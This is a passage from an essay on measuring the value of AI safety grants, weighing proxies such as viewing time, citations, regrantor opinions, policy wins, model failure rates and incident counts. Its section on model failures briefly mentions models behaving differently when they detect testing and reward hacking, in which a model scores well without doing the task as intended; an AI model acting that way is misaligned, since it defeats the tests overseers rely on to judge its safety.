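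Mox has used a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to argue for a paid three-month fellowship for 20 video makers. If later funding depends on that figure, the fellows will have a reason to choose subjects that hold attention over subjects that matter. A funder could instead show a video to randomly chosen people and check months later how many had applied for training or contacted a politician. Outreach in other fields also lacks evidence of its results. A commenter on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two* notes that many documentaries cover animal welfare, but there is no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals.

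### Citations and expert opinion

Citations are the obvious thing to count when judging research grants. At a 2025 conference session run by Nottingham, participants spent an hour discussing which citations should count and how to weigh one in an academic paper against one in a newspaper. They did not agree on a standard.

Attention from other researchers depends on novelty as well as usefulness. Gavin Leech co-wrote a survey of AI safety research in 2023 and received a grant to update it in 2024. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson judged the update about as comprehensive as the original, but readers on the forum where both appeared gave it roughly half as many votes. An out-of-date survey is of little use to a newcomer, so the second grant may have been as valuable as the first.

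Unlike a citation count, an expert's judgment can allow for this. Manifund gives budgets to people who know the field, whom it calls regrantors, and lets them choose projects. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that five of them gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of AI far more capable than people. One of the five, the safety researcher Ethan Perez, wrote that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his research. His statement is more informative than a citation because he could say what he had done differently.

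Still, five favourable opinions may not be five independent pieces of evidence, because regrantors read one another's comments and ask the same people for references. They also disagree; Neel Nanda helped pay for Leech's update but was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI often disagreed about which grants were good enough to recommend.

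Expert opinion is also easy to influence once applicants know whose opinion counts. A researcher can choose topics that a regrantor likes, and both may be unaware of the influence.

### Laws and company policies

Policy changes seem closer to the final outcome than citations or minutes. Muehlhauser lists several that he thinks arguably count as progress on the worst risks, including export controls on chips, a network of government AI safety institutes, a draft code of practice under the European Union's AI law, and AI companies' own safety policies.

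He attributes most of this progress to dozens of people who worked for years, mainly out of public view. That makes it hard to credit any one grant. If ten groups helped to pass a law and each claims full credit, donors who add up the claims will count the law ten times. An evaluator would also have to guess how much sooner the law passed because of the grant, as GiveWell did for pesticide bans.

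Rules for AI are also harder to check than bans on lead paint. If a government requires AI companies to assess their models, an inspector can check that the assessments exist, but it is much harder to tell whether they would catch a dangerous model. Founders Pledge, which made five grants for AI evaluation and oversight in the first half of 2026, thinks regulators have the authority to test the most capable models but lack the means to test for the right risks or compare results. It also warns that governments can dismantle the institutions meant to use the tests. A count of laws passed would miss both problems, and advocates judged by that count may settle for weak laws.

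### Model failures and real incidents

Technical research can be judged by whether AI models fail less often. Founders Pledge reports that leading models often comply when asked to persuade a user towards harmful ends. A researcher could put the same 1,000 requests to a model before and after applying a new safety technique. If the model complied with 200 before and 20 after, the technique cut failures on that test by 90%.

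Unlike most of the other proxies, this one allows a proper experiment, because the researcher can hold everything else constant and repeat the test on other models. But developers can train a model to pass a particular test without making it safer elsewhere, so the test should use requests the developers haven't seen. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Manifund's regrantors have funded work on that problem and an attempt to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

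Rare failures are harder to measure. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If people make a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures. A low rate of small failures in today's models may also be weak evidence of how a far more capable model would behave.

Counts of real incidents avoid the gap between tests and actual use, but they depend heavily on how much people use AI and how carefully anyone looks for harm. If use triples while the rate of harm per use halves, the number of incidents rises by 50%. A grant that improves detection could also raise the count, and a company judged by its count would have a reason to report less. An evaluator would need the number of incidents per use, sorted by severity, and rules that force companies to report them. Even then, one grant of a million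 dollars would rarely make a visible difference to the total.

### The dispute over scoring rubrics

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had closed for lack of money, argued that the main AI safety funders combined these proxies informally, without written rubrics that award points for specific achievements. He named Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. All five had turned his group down, so he was not neutral, but he published their explanations, and none contained a breakdown of scores.

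He had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and the results were public. By contrast, Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, without explaining how it had assessed them. It publishes general criteria, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but says it weighs them "holistically".

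The critic sent the funders his article before publishing it, and he said their corrections did not affect his main point. One grantmaker told him that explicit targets would invite abuse. If a funder gave points for meetings with Congress, advocates might arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critic answered that a rubric could also score the quality of the meetings, and that funders could overrule the total if they explained why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that no functional fund had formal criteria. The critic rebutted this with examples from other foundations. The manager added that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another of its managers had once liked the idea of scoring projects by "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe. He had since concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders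 mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement.

The comparison with homelessness is weaker than it looks, because a bed for someone who would otherwise sleep outside is part of what the funder wants, whereas a meeting with a politician is valuable only if it leads to something else. A rubric would make funders treat applicants more consistently, but it could still reward the wrong things. The better argument for written scores is that someone can later check whether the high-scoring grants did better.

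Funders were still arguing about their methods a year later. A participant in a May 2026 discussion, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, described how people who advise the Survival and Flourishing Fund investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars using "common-sense models". He asked why Coefficient Giving says it needs so many more skilled grantmakers if this approach works, and added that the fund may be doing harm if it doesn't. Determining whether it works would require evidence about how the grants turned out.

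### Looking back at grants

Such evidence is scarce. Manifund's public list covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million and often includes the regrantor's reasons, but it doesn't record what each grant achieved. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, reviewed some of the past grants and picked out three as especially good, though he called his opinions "low-confidence".

| Grant | From regrantors | What Richardson counts as success |
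|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a new line of research | $143,200 | Several papers, a conference and $500,000 from another funder |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Subscribers up from 26,000 to 51,000, and early coverage of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek |
| Leech's survey of AI safety research | $9,000 | A comprehensive update and more money from other donors |

Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money without Manifund, so the grant may have gained it only a few months. One of Timaeus's founders says the public grant gave the research credibility and probably helped to secure the later $500,000. When funders follow one another, the amount raised depends partly on who gave first, so the later funding does not independently confirm that the first grant was good.

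Hazell's examples have a different weakness, which is that he chose them because they went well. He also says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. To judge Coefficient Giving's skill, an outsider would need to see every grant it made in 2019, including those that led nowhere, and what its staff expected at the time. Longview says its grant recommendations include quantitative predictions, which would make this kind of review possible if Longview also published the results.

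FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* (2026) tries to predict the results of particular grants. One forecast accounts for later funding of the same researchers by large institutions, which reduces the difference the original small grants could make. It also counts adoption of the research only by people unaffiliated with the grantee, which is sensible because a grantee can easily persuade its friends to use its work. In another forecast, FutureSearch warns that the recipients would have produced something without the grant, so the alternative is not "no outputs".

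Organisational changes also complicate forecasts like these. Timaeus has merged into Resolution, a larger non-profit that aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. If Resolution publishes an important result in 2028, an evaluator will have to decide how much of it to credit to a grant from 2023.

### Which comparisons the proxies allow

Grantmakers can rank two training programmes by how many graduates get jobs, if both programmes also follow up similar applicants they rejected and their graduates do similar work. They can rank two videos by viewing time if the videos are of the same kind and for the same audience, because the disputed quality weights then roughly cancel out. They can rank two safety techniques by their failure rates on the same models, provided the developers have not seen the tests. Citations and policy counts are much weaker evidence, and for grants judged by those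 measures I would sooner trust experts who wrote down their predictions beforehand.

To compare different kinds of grant, a funder needs a later result that they share. At 200 adjusted minutes per dollar, $25,000 buys 5 million adjusted minutes, while in the earlier invented example it bought one added year of research. If a survey showed that 5 million adjusted minutes of a channel led one extra viewer to spend five years in safety research, the channel would be the better buy. Such a survey would be difficult but possible, and the funder would still have to assume that the two researchers were equally good.

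The same approach cannot compare these grants with malaria nets. Averting one death with nets costs $5,500, which would buy about 1.1 million adjusted minutes. To match the nets, those minutes would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by 1 in 8 billion. Viewing figures, job records and test scores cannot show whether they do.

Some harms from AI already happen often enough to be measured in a trial. Manifund's regrantors have given about $15,000 to research on AI scams that target older people. A trial could measure how much money a protective programme saves its participants, and GiveWell could then use its usual weights for income to compare that saving with the benefits of malaria nets. A donor could not extend the result from scams to the risk of extinction.
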